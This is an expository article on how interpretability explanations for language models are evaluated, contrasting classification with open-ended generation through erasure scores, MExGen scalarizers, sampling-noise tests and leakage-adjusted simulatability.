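# Evaluating interpretability on open-ended generation and on classification: what is harder, how studies narrow their scope, and what the narrowing costs

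## What a class label gives an evaluator

Interpretability research tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced its output. For a language model, an explanation may highlight the input words that mattered most, describe a computation inside the network, or consist of a few sentences the model writes about its answer. Any of these can be wrong, so researchers need ways to check them, and how hard that is depends a good deal on the task. In a classification task, the answer is one of a short, fixed list of options, such as "positive" or "negative", yes or no, or A to D. In open-ended generation, the answer is free text, and many answers with different wording and content would be acceptable.

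Most of the standard checks were developed on classification tasks. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes two of them as widely adopted and defines both using the probability of a predicted class. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for comparing explanation methods and lists its focus on classification tasks as a limitation.

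If the output is free text, it is hard to tell whether it has changed, and if the explanation is free text, it is hard to tell exactly what to test. A task can have either difficulty without the other.

| | The explanation marks or scores parts of the input | The explanation is free text |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is a label** | A model labels a film review "positive", and the explanation highlights the word "superb". | A model answers "no" to "Can a goldfish live in seawater?" and writes a sentence saying why. |
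| **The output is free text** | A model summarises a news article, and the explanation gives each sentence of the article a score for its influence on the summary. | A model writes advice for someone with a headache, then a paragraph on how it arrived at that advice. |

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often confused the two. They gave the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

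An explanation can help people do their jobs better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the better-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

A third property, simulatability, is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. The inputs have to be different because an explanation can give away the answer on its original input just by restating that answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, mentions simulatability as a way to evaluate natural-language explanations, which have no reference explanation to compare against.

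Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of known-faithful explanations to score new ones against, except for models so simple that one can read the reasons for their outputs from their weights. People have marked the words that would justify a label in many thousands of texts, but those marks record why a person would give that label, not why the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

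Evaluators can treat the explanation as a prediction about the model and test it. If the words it identifies drove the answer, deleting them should change the answer.

### Erasure scores on a film review

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned that idea into two scores. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, though the two scores make no use of the marks. Write *x* for the input, *r* for the highlighted words, *j* for the class the model predicted on the full input, and *m*(·)ⱼ for the probability the model gives that class. Then

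comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r* alone)ⱼ

Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.92 for a review, a few paragraphs long, that criticizes a thin plot and praises the cast. The explanation highlights a few words, including "superb". Deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57. Keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.88, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. Both results support the explanation, because the prediction depended on the highlighted words and they were nearly enough to produce it.

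The names are a little misleading, since a *low* sufficiency score means that the words suffice. Some researchers rescale the score so that higher is better, as Li, He and colleagues (2023) do in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, so a reader comparing numbers across papers has to check which version each one uses. Either of the original scores can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after the supposed reasons were removed.

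Many methods score every word instead of picking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete or keep the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also run the same procedure on random word scores as a baseline. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the input. On film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random scores.

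The same experiment shows that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. DeYoung and colleagues also scored words by attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different words. On film reviews, attention matched the evidence people had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match), but its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129. Similarly, Dhaini and colleagues later found that, with a different classifier on film reviews, one method did best overall on their faithfulness measures and another did best on plausibility.

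### The same review as a summary

Suppose the same model writes a three-sentence summary of the review, and someone wants to know which parts of the review drove the summary. The subtraction that gave 0.57 relied on several things that the label provided.

A class label gives an evaluator a closed set of answers. The figure of 0.92 comes from a model with two options, whose probabilities add up to one. A summary has no such short list of options. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²⁸² possible texts 60 tokens long. Even the summary the model wrote has a tiny probability. If each of its 60 tokens had a one-in-two chance, the probability of the whole summary would be about 10⁻¹⁸.

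The label also gives the evaluator one number to track. In the standard measures, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains, the evaluator uses only the classifier's score for the class it predicted, and holds that class fixed while the input changes. An evaluator could try the same with a summary of a review by tracking the probability of the original summary as words are removed from the review. But that is the probability of one wording. If the shortened review makes the model prefer "the cast is excellent" to "the acting is superb", the probability drops even though the content stays the same.

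The other option is to have the model write a second summary from the shortened review and compare the two texts. This requires a scalarizer, a function that turns the comparison into a number, and the result depends on which function one picks. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts both ERASER scores this way. The model writes once from the selected passages alone and once from everything else, a function compares each new text with the original sentence, and the score is the difference between the two results. One of the functions uses a second model that classifies two sentences as agreeing, contradicting each other or neutral. The method discards "neutral" and uses agreement's share of the remainder.

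In effect, this rebuilds a two-way label. One drawback is that a new sentence on a quite different subject, which would ordinarily count as neutral, must now be scored somewhere between agreement and contradiction. In the experiments, deleting the right passages also had limited effect under every method, since a model can write plausible text from memory. For example, it may write much the same summary of a well-known film with half the review missing. Classifiers have this problem to a lesser degree.

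A class label also makes it clear whether the answer changed. With two labels, if the probability of "positive" falls from 0.92 to 0.35, "negative" has the remaining 0.65 and the answer has flipped. If the second of two summaries calls the cast "good" where the first said "superb", or leaves out the thin plot, whether it counts as a different answer depends on what the reader wanted from the summary. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, include the lack of a threshold for such changes among 17 difficulties in explaining generated text. They suggest choosing alterations whose effect is beyond dispute, such as making a subject plural so that the verb has to agree. That is sensible, but it works by returning to cases with a right answer.

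Chance performance is harder to define for generated text than for class labels. If two labels are equally common, guessing gets half of them right, so an observer who correctly predicts 55% of a model's labels has learned very little from the explanation. Nobody can state the equivalent rate for summaries. Summaries of two unrelated film reviews already resemble each other, since both mention a film, a cast and an opinion, and the measured resemblance depends on the comparison function. Random highlights can still serve as a baseline for generation. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, choosing sentences at random gave negative scores, while the proposed method gave positive ones.

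Finally, the label has little noise. Running the classifier again on the same review gives 0.92 again, apart from rounding. A model that writes text usually draws each token at random from its probabilities, so two summaries of the unchanged review will differ. The evaluator therefore needs many runs per deletion to show that deleting words changes the summary more than rerunning the model does. Amara and colleagues point out that a new random seed can change the output and the entire explanation. They propose explanations that cover the probabilities of many likely next tokens instead of only the sampled one. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but an early change in wording can still change the rest of the text.

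An evaluator can recover most of what a class label provides by explaining one token at a time. Choosing the next token is a classification over the vocabulary, so it has a closed set of options and a probability to track. But a 60-token summary then needs 60 explanations, many of them for words like "the". Amara and colleagues hold that a token is worth explaining only if something in the input strongly influenced it, and that function words often fail this condition. Any explanation of such a token can pass a faithfulness test, but none is informative. It is also unclear how 60 explanations of single tokens would combine into a reason why the summary praised the cast.

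These problems all come from the output, but a free-text explanation causes another even when the output is a plain label, because the evaluator has to know what to erase. A highlight marks the words to erase, but with an explanation like "The reviewer admires the performances", someone has to decide which words of the review it covers. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) faces this problem with an image classifier whose decisions it explains in short descriptions. Its evaluation includes a deletion test in which a separate tool finds the image region that matches the description and the evaluator masks it, which should lower the class probability. The test fails when the evidence is spread across the image or when two descriptions point to the same place. For example, "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover nearly the same pixels, so masking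 them cannot show which of the two the classifier used.

### Weaknesses of erasure on classification

Evaluation with class labels still has unsolved problems. Deleting "superb" from the review leaves "the acting is and", a string unlike most of the model's training data. If the label's probability then falls, the cause may be either the missing word or the broken sentence.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give the example of a classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Each word's importance score compares the classifier's answer on that word with its answer on a placeholder that replaces it. The classifier never saw the placeholder in training, so its answer there depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. The method of erasing words also mattered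 in their experiments. On one sentiment dataset, erasing the same words lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more when they replaced the words' internal representations with zeros than when they used the placeholder.

To address this, they also trained the classifier on partly erased texts, so that such inputs would no longer be unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, but it changed the explanation scores a lot. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62 on a scale of 100. Hase and colleagues take this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with text unlike its training data. Some of the drop could reflect a real change in comprehensiveness, since the retrained classifier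 is a different model and may rely on different words. Dhaini and colleagues perturb words only partially instead of deleting them, because they consider measurements based on complete removal inaccurate.

The scores also depend on properties of the model unrelated to the quality of the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two models whose correct explanations are known. Each outputs a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, and the perfect explanation of each model is its list of weights. Deleting the inputs one by one, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies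 on fewer inputs.

Redundancy has a similar effect. If a review praises the cast twice and either passage alone would produce the same prediction, deleting one of them changes nothing. Edin and colleagues tested real classifiers on a single dataset and found that the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model and weak for the second. They counted eleven published studies that compare raw scores across models. Their correction rescales each score between the lowest and highest values attainable for that model and input. Finding those values requires a search over the orders in which the words could be deleted.

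The measures also disagree with one another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) ranked four explanations of a classifier's prediction for one sentence from a sentiment dataset, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked last on sufficiency but first on the share of words one must delete before the label flips. The method that ranked first on sufficiency ranked last on that second measure.

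To find out which measures to trust, researchers built sets of 8,000 pairs, each with one explanation from a real method and one made of random scores, and counted how often each measure ranked the real one higher. Even the best measure, comprehensiveness, did so only about 77% of the time for a classifier built on the language model BERT, and sufficiency did so about 74% of the time. A measure based only on whether deleting the top word flips the label scored 8%, mostly because the label seldom flips and the two explanations tie. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that evaluators should use several different measures and report where they disagree, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem.

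Part of the disagreement may be permanent. Shanklin and colleagues construct a small classifier with four inputs for which the two ERASER scores rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Expressed as probabilities, the first explanation has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, and the second has 0.70 and 0.95. The first is better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the second is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Neither score is mistaken. A highlight on "superb" can mean that the label depends on that word or that the word is enough for the label, and these are different claims about the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which claim to test, so the choice has to depend on what people will use the explanation for. They apply this approach to the notices in which American lenders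 must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The purpose of the notice supports comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, but it doesn't settle how to rank two factors that count against the applicant only when they occur together.

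## Attributing a generated summary to parts of its source

Input attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. The best-known methods need a numerical output, such as a classifier's probability for "positive". *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which extends two of these methods, LIME and SHAP, to models that summarize an article or answer a question about a passage. In one example, a model summarizes a news article about skeletal remains. The highest scores go to "further skeletal remains", which the summary closely paraphrases, and "M54", which the summary turns into "motorway".

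### From an article to a set of scores

MExGen first splits the source into units, usually sentences, which a parser can split further into phrases of up to ten words or into single words. Punctuation and formatting get no score. In question answering, the question gets no score either.

The next step is to delete some units and run the model again. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a short passage about Beyoncé and a question about her birthplace. Given the full passage, the model answers "She was born and raised in Houston". Deleting the clause about her rise to fame doesn't change the answer. Deleting "and raised" as well changes it to "She was born in Houston", and deleting the whole second sentence makes the model reply that the answer is not in the context. A scalarizer scores each new answer by comparing it with the original, and these three get 1.0, 0.4 and 0.01.

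If the model's probabilities are available, the evaluator can feed the model the shortened source with the original summary and read off the probability of each summary token, without generating a new summary. Suppose the average log probability per token is −0.60 with the full article and −1.10 without the third sentence. These averages correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.55 and 0.33.

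The last step turns these numbers into a score for each unit, which MExGen can do in three ways. Leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time and uses the drop as the score, so the third sentence above gets −0.60 − (−1.10) = 0.50. If two sentences in an article state the same fact, both get a score near zero.

C-LIME, a variant of LIME, deletes up to three units at once. It then fits a linear model that predicts the scalarizer's value by adding up the weights of the remaining units, and each unit's weight is its score. Some of the shortened articles lack both copies of a repeated fact, so both copies get some credit. C-LIME needs about five to ten shortened articles per unit, whereas LIME uses thousands in total by default. The third option, L-SHAP, averages a unit's effect over cases in which some of its near neighbours are also missing.

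To save computation, MExGen scores whole sentences first and splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. For the larger summarization models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split the top quarter of sentences.

### Six scalarizers

| Scalarizer | What it measures | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | How probable the original output is, given the shortened source | Probabilities |
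| Sim | Similarity between embeddings of the two outputs (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) | Text only |
| BERT | How well the tokens of the two outputs match, using an embedding for each token in context | Text only |
| BART | How probable the original output is when a separate model reads the new output | Text only |
| SUMM | Nearly the same as BART, following an example in the SHAP software | Text only |
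| Log NLI | How strongly the two outputs imply each other, according to a model trained to judge this | Text only |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked the units of each source under every scalarizer and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They did this for DistilBART, a small summarization model, on the news articles of the XSUM dataset, and for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The five scalarizers that use only text had pairwise correlations between 0.63 and 0.95. Log Prob's correlations with those five were only 0.37 to 0.58.

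Part of the reason may be that Log Prob can change even when a deletion leaves the output unchanged. If removing a phrase makes the original summary slightly less probable but the model still generates it, Log Prob falls while the five text-only scalarizers stay the same.

The disagreement looks much smaller when comparing scores instead of ranks. On SQuAD with C-LIME, the cosine similarity between Log Prob's scores and those of the other scalarizers was 0.82 to 0.86, while the rank correlations were 0.37 to 0.39. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, so the scalarizers probably agree on the few words that matter most and order the rest differently. A reader who looks only at the darkest highlights may therefore see much the same words whichever scalarizer was used, but the ranking of minor phrases depends on that choice.

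### Testing the scores by deletion

To test an explanation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues delete units from the source, highest-scoring first, until a fifth of its tokens are gone. They plot the fall in a scalarizer's value and take the area under the curve. This works like comprehensiveness, with a scalarizer in place of the class probability. A larger area means the output depended more on the units the explanation scored highest, though areas are comparable only within one combination of model, dataset and scalarizer.

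They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's method for long texts. PartitionSHAP explains each output token separately, so they summed its scores over the whole output. C-LIME and L-SHAP both did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBART on XSUM, the areas were 13.6 for C-LIME, 13.8 for L-SHAP and 9.4 for PartitionSHAP. For Llama-3-8B on SQuAD, they were 56.4, 57.0 and 38.5 in the same order. The exception was Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail, another news dataset, where PartitionSHAP did slightly better, with 33.2 against 32.1 for C-LIME and 32.0 for L-SHAP. Leave-one-out, a simpler method, was close behind C-LIME and L-SHAP in nearly every combination, with 13.1 for DistilBART on XSUM.

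This test is partly circular, because MExGen estimates how much each deletion lowers a scalarizer's value and the test then measures how much the deletions lower that same value. Explanations generally did best when the same scalarizer was used for both the explanation and the test. But the circularity doesn't fully explain MExGen's advantage. On both XSUM and SQuAD, C-LIME with the BERT scalarizer beat PartitionSHAP even when the test used Log Prob, which PartitionSHAP was built to explain. Explanations made with Log Prob also did well when tested with the other scalarizers, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend Log Prob when probabilities are available.

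The choice of scalarizer mattered more when models were asked to explain themselves. Each model was given its own summary and the article's numbered units, and was asked to list the units that had been most important.

| Model and dataset | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B, XSUM | Log Prob | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, XSUM | BART | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Granite-3.3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | Log Prob | 17.3 | 7.1 |
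| Granite-3.3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | BART | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | BART | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/Daily Mail | BART | 14.1 | 13.5 |

For Granite, C-LIME scored about twice as high as the model's own ranking under Log Prob, but only about a quarter to a third higher under BART. C-LIME had an advantage because it built its explanation using the same scalarizer that graded it, which the model had no access to. For DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, the gap on CNN/Daily Mail was small enough that this advantage might explain it.

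### What 88 readers preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed highlighted articles to 88 people at a large technology company who worked with language models. The articles came from a set of ten XSUM examples, which DistilBART had summarized. For each pair of explanations, participants chose which better explained how the model had produced the summary and which they preferred.

BERT beat Log Prob by 57% to 35% on the first question and by 64% to 31% on the second. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP on both questions (p = 0.011 and 0.007), although the two methods had performed almost equally in the deletion test. Ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly, although their deletion results had differed clearly.

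These answers measure plausibility, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues say much the same in their list of limitations. They still infer from the preference for BERT that access to only a model's text may sometimes involve no loss, but a preference for more plausible highlights doesn't support that.

### The sampling noise floor

In these experiments every model always chose its most probable next token, whereas models in ordinary use usually sample at random.

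Suppose a model that samples its tokens summarizes the same article twice, and the two summaries have a similarity of 0.70. Someone then deletes a sentence from the article, and the next summary has a similarity of 0.65 to the first summary. The deletion's apparent effect is 0.05, the difference between the two similarities. Measuring from a perfect 1 would give 0.35, but 0.30 of that appears without any deletion. Even the 0.05 could be chance, because each similarity comes from a single pair of summaries, and another two summaries of the unchanged article might have a similarity of 0.62 or 0.78.

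Always choosing the most probable token hides this floor. The unchanged article then gives a similarity of 1, so the evaluator attributes the whole drop to the deletion, even if the deletion only led the model to choose a different opening word. Log Prob is less affected because it rescores a fixed text. Its randomness comes from which summary the evaluator happened to start with.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. They sample several outputs from the original input and the same number from the changed one. They compute the similarity of every pair of outputs from the original input, and of every pair with one output from each input, then measure the distance between these two sets of similarities. To check whether that distance could be due to chance, they repeatedly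 shuffle all the outputs into two random groups and recompute it. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the observed one.

One experiment put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a medical question. For GPT-4, the distance was 0.22 for the doctor, which was not significant, and 0.32 for a comedian, which was significant (p < 0.001). Without the significance test, a reader might have mistaken the distance of 0.22 for an effect. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but non-medical roles did in five of the eight combinations of model and role.

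The test detects only differences that the similarity function captures, and Rauba and colleagues found that p-values and effect sizes were sensitive to the embedding model. They also found that changes were harder to detect in longer inputs. This is a drawback for summarization, where the deletion may be one sentence out of thirty.

Testing all thirty sentences also requires more summaries per version. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, Rauba and colleagues' default correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. Five summaries per version would be too few, because ten summaries can form two groups of five in only 252 ways, so the p-value can't go much below 1/252, or 0.004. The minimum is six per version, or 186 summaries to explain one, compared with 31 for leave-one-out without sampling.

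*MaxShapley* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, for search tools that write an answer from several sources. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The method calculates each source's share of the credit from those scores, without judging a new answer after each deletion. This makes the attributions more stable, but support is weaker evidence of influence than a deletion that changes the answer, because a source can support a point that the model would have written from memory anyway.

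### Scoring every fifth token

Another way to avoid evaluating free text is to look at the model's probabilities for one next token at a time. In January 2026, Huang and Chan did this for both classification and open-ended generation in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. For classification, they scored only the label word, using IMDb film reviews and single sentences from SST2, both labeled positive or negative, and yes-or-no questions from BoolQ. For open-ended generation, they scored every fifth token the model generated and averaged the results. They used TellMeWhy, where the model explains why a character in a story did something, and WikiBio, where it continues a biography from its first two sentences.

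They started from two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, had used for generative models. These are versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that remove words at random, with probabilities set by the explanation. For Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and otherwise zeros replace its embedding. For Soft-NC the chances are reversed, so high-scoring words tend to disappear. Each measure compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If *D*₀ is the distance when zeros replace the entire input, then

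Soft-NS = max(0, *D*₀ − *D* with important words kept) / *D*₀

Soft-NC = *D* with important words removed / *D*₀

Suppose blanking the whole input moves the distribution by 0.80, keeping mainly the important words moves it by 0.30, and removing mainly those words moves it by 0.60. Soft-NS is then (0.80 − 0.30)/0.80 = 0.625, and Soft-NC is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Higher is better for both. Soft-NC can exceed 1 because a partly erased input sometimes moves the distribution further than a blank one does.

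Huang and Chan noticed that the scores in the Soft-NS test determine how many words stay as well as which ones. Two explanations can rank 100 words identically but have average scores of 0.4 and 0.1. The test then keeps about 40 words for the first and about 10 for the second. The first will probably get a better result because the model receives more of the text, even though the rankings are the same.

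The effect was large on IMDb with Llama 3.1 8B. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than all six established attribution methods, which kept between 8 and 21 words and got between 0.032 and 0.089. The problem was smaller with Soft-NC, where random scores got 0.005 and the six methods got 0.004 to 0.006.

To correct for this, Huang and Chan raise all the scores of an explanation to whichever power makes their average equal a target π, so every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For instance, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.45 to 0.29 and leaves the order unchanged. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. They call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

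After the correction, random scores ranked last on π-Soft-NS for all five datasets, with both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which is good evidence that the correction works, at least for sufficiency. The π-Soft-NC results are less reassuring, since random scores ranked first among all nine options on SST2 with Mistral. Most methods also beat random scores only when the target was above about one half.

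Huang and Chan also introduced an attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines attention with gradients (how much the next token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, responds to small changes inside the model). It had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models. On Llama, that lead depends on BoolQ, where Grad-ELLM scored 2.398, several times its score on any other dataset. Without BoolQ, three other methods have higher averages. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM that scored best on these measures for each dataset and model, while they ran most of the competing methods with default settings.

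The table directly compares classification and generation using their π-Soft-NC results for Grad-ELLM and for Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect.

| Model and method | IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Grad-ELLM | 0.437 | 0.315 | 2.398 | 0.649 | 0.797 |
| Llama, Value Zeroing | 0.420 | 0.304 | 1.557 | 0.736 | 0.812 |
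| Llama, random scores | 0.412 | 0.312 | 1.888 | 0.622 | 0.663 |
| Mistral, Grad-ELLM | 0.436 | 0.431 | 0.497 | 0.593 | 0.645 |
| Mistral, Value Zeroing | 0.400 | 0.314 | 0.468 | 0.632 | 0.765 |
| Mistral, random scores | 0.420 | 0.466 | 0.403 | 0.592 | 0.615 |

With both models, Grad-ELLM beats Value Zeroing on all three classification datasets and loses to it on both open-ended ones. Testing only on classification would therefore have led to choosing the worse method for open-ended generation. The pattern may not be general, though. Some of the gaps are small, the results have no margins of error, and on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Grad-ELLM beats Value Zeroing on all five datasets.

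Scoring single tokens also misses part of what makes generation different from classification. As Huang and Chan define the measures, only the input is masked, so the model can still read the words it has already written. By the twentieth token of a biography, those words may determine much of what comes next. The measures record how the next token's probabilities shift, but don't show whether the finished biography would have had different content.

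*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) still reports Soft-NC and Soft-NS without the correction. On a test of long-range word associations with the model GPT-J, HETA had a Soft-NC of 10.3, and the next-best method had 2.05. One can't tell how much of that lead reflects better attribution without knowing how many words each method kept.

### Progress on the 2024 list of problems

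Amara and colleagues sorted the 17 difficulties they listed into six about building test sets, four about producing explanations and seven about evaluating them. Later work has dealt with some better than others.

One of the test-set problems is deciding which output tokens merit explanation. Amara and colleagues suggest having people make this choice while building the dataset. MExGen doesn't require the choice because it explains the whole output at once, which suits a reader who wants to know where a summary came from. Huang and Chan explain every fifth token, whether or not it merits explanation, so they sometimes explain words like "the". Pramanik and colleagues come closest to what Amara and colleagues suggest. They built 2,000 passages that join part of a story to a science text and end with a science question, and they explain only the first token of the answer. When the question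 is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly occurs, that token comes from "leaves", and a good explanation should point to the science text. The target is clear, but only because the question has a short correct answer.

The same dataset also helps with the shortage of known correct explanations. Amara and colleagues point out that knowing the decisive words doesn't settle what scores the remaining words should get. But Pramanik and colleagues only need to know which half of the passage contains the evidence. They define their measure as the share of attribution on the evidence minus the share on the story, so it can't exceed 1. However, the scores they report go up to 5.10, so those scores must be on some other scale.

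Several partial solutions exist for explanations that change with the random seed. MExGen's experiments remove the randomness without measuring it. Pramanik and colleagues varied the sampling settings and used three seeds. Their method's faithfulness and alignment scores changed by less than 1%, while competing methods' scores typically changed by 2–5%. But these scores are for whole datasets, and they can stay steady while the explanation of a particular summary changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) builds its scores from the conditional probabilities from which a model samples its tokens, which is close to the probabilistic explanations that Amara and colleagues proposed. Its experiments cover eight models but only seven prompts.

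Tokenizers cause a smaller problem by splitting words. Amara and colleagues give the example of "Himalayas", which becomes "Himal" and "ayas", so a method may give the two halves different scores. MExGen solves this for the input by scoring words, phrases and sentences.

Unnatural inputs remain a problem, since MExGen deletes phrases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried having a language model fill the gaps with other words but have so far found no measurable benefit. The random masking in Soft-NC and Soft-NS was meant to disrupt the input less than deleting whole sets of words, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the masked inputs may still differ from natural text.

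Amara and colleagues also asked how large a change in the output has to be before it counts. Rauba and colleagues' test gives a threshold for telling a change from sampling noise. It doesn't show whether the change matters, because with enough samples even a trivial shift in wording becomes statistically significant, so they rely on the user to specify which input changes should affect the output. In one of their medical examples, a new patient name shouldn't change the recommendation, but a cholesterol reading that moves the patient into another risk group should. This is easier to specify for a treatment guideline than for a summary of a news article.

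## Predicting yes-or-no answers from a model's explanation

A model that answers "no" to "Can a goldfish live in seawater?" can also write a sentence explaining why. The answer is a label, so an evaluator can easily see whether it changes, but the explanation doesn't mark which words to delete from the question to test for a change. Many researchers therefore compared such explanations with ones people had written for the same question, usually using BLEU, which measures how many short phrases two texts share.

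A high BLEU score shows that the model wrote what a person would have written, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that BLEU can reward the wrong explanation. Suppose the correct answer is A and the model picks B. The human explanation argues for A, so the model scores higher by defending A than by explaining why it picked B.

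They instead scored explanations by simulatability, with the observer predicting the model's answer to the original question rather than a different one. The observer was T5-Base, a small language model they trained to make these predictions.

### Explanations that give the answer away

The observer's accuracy is a poor measure by itself because an explanation can give away the answer, a problem called label leakage. One example question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and "exhaustion" is one of the options. The explanation states that such a runner is "likely to be exhausted", so an observer can pick that option without reading the question.

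Discarding every explanation that leaks would leave very few. Estimates made with T5 put the share of human explanations that leak at about 85% in CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and about 97% in SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

Hase and colleagues instead have the observer predict the model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The gain for each example is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Then

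LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for non-leaking explanations)

where LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 98%, while the other 100 lower it from 70% to 60%. The plain average gain is 24.2 points, but LAS is only (28 − 10)/2 = 9 points.

On SNLI, two ways of training a model to explain itself produced explanations with similar BLEU scores (19.5 and 20.9) but different LAS scores (−15.8 and 6.7). The observer's plain accuracy wouldn't have shown the problem either, since it was 93.7% even with the worse explanations. Crowdworkers' ratings didn't track LAS either, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the model's answer.

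The correction has two weaknesses. An observer who can get the answer from the explanation alone will nearly always be right after reading it, so the half of the score that comes from leaking explanations mostly reflects how hard the answer was to guess without the explanation. The other half can depend on very few examples. If 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score, which may be why the 6.7 above has a margin of error of 4.5 points.

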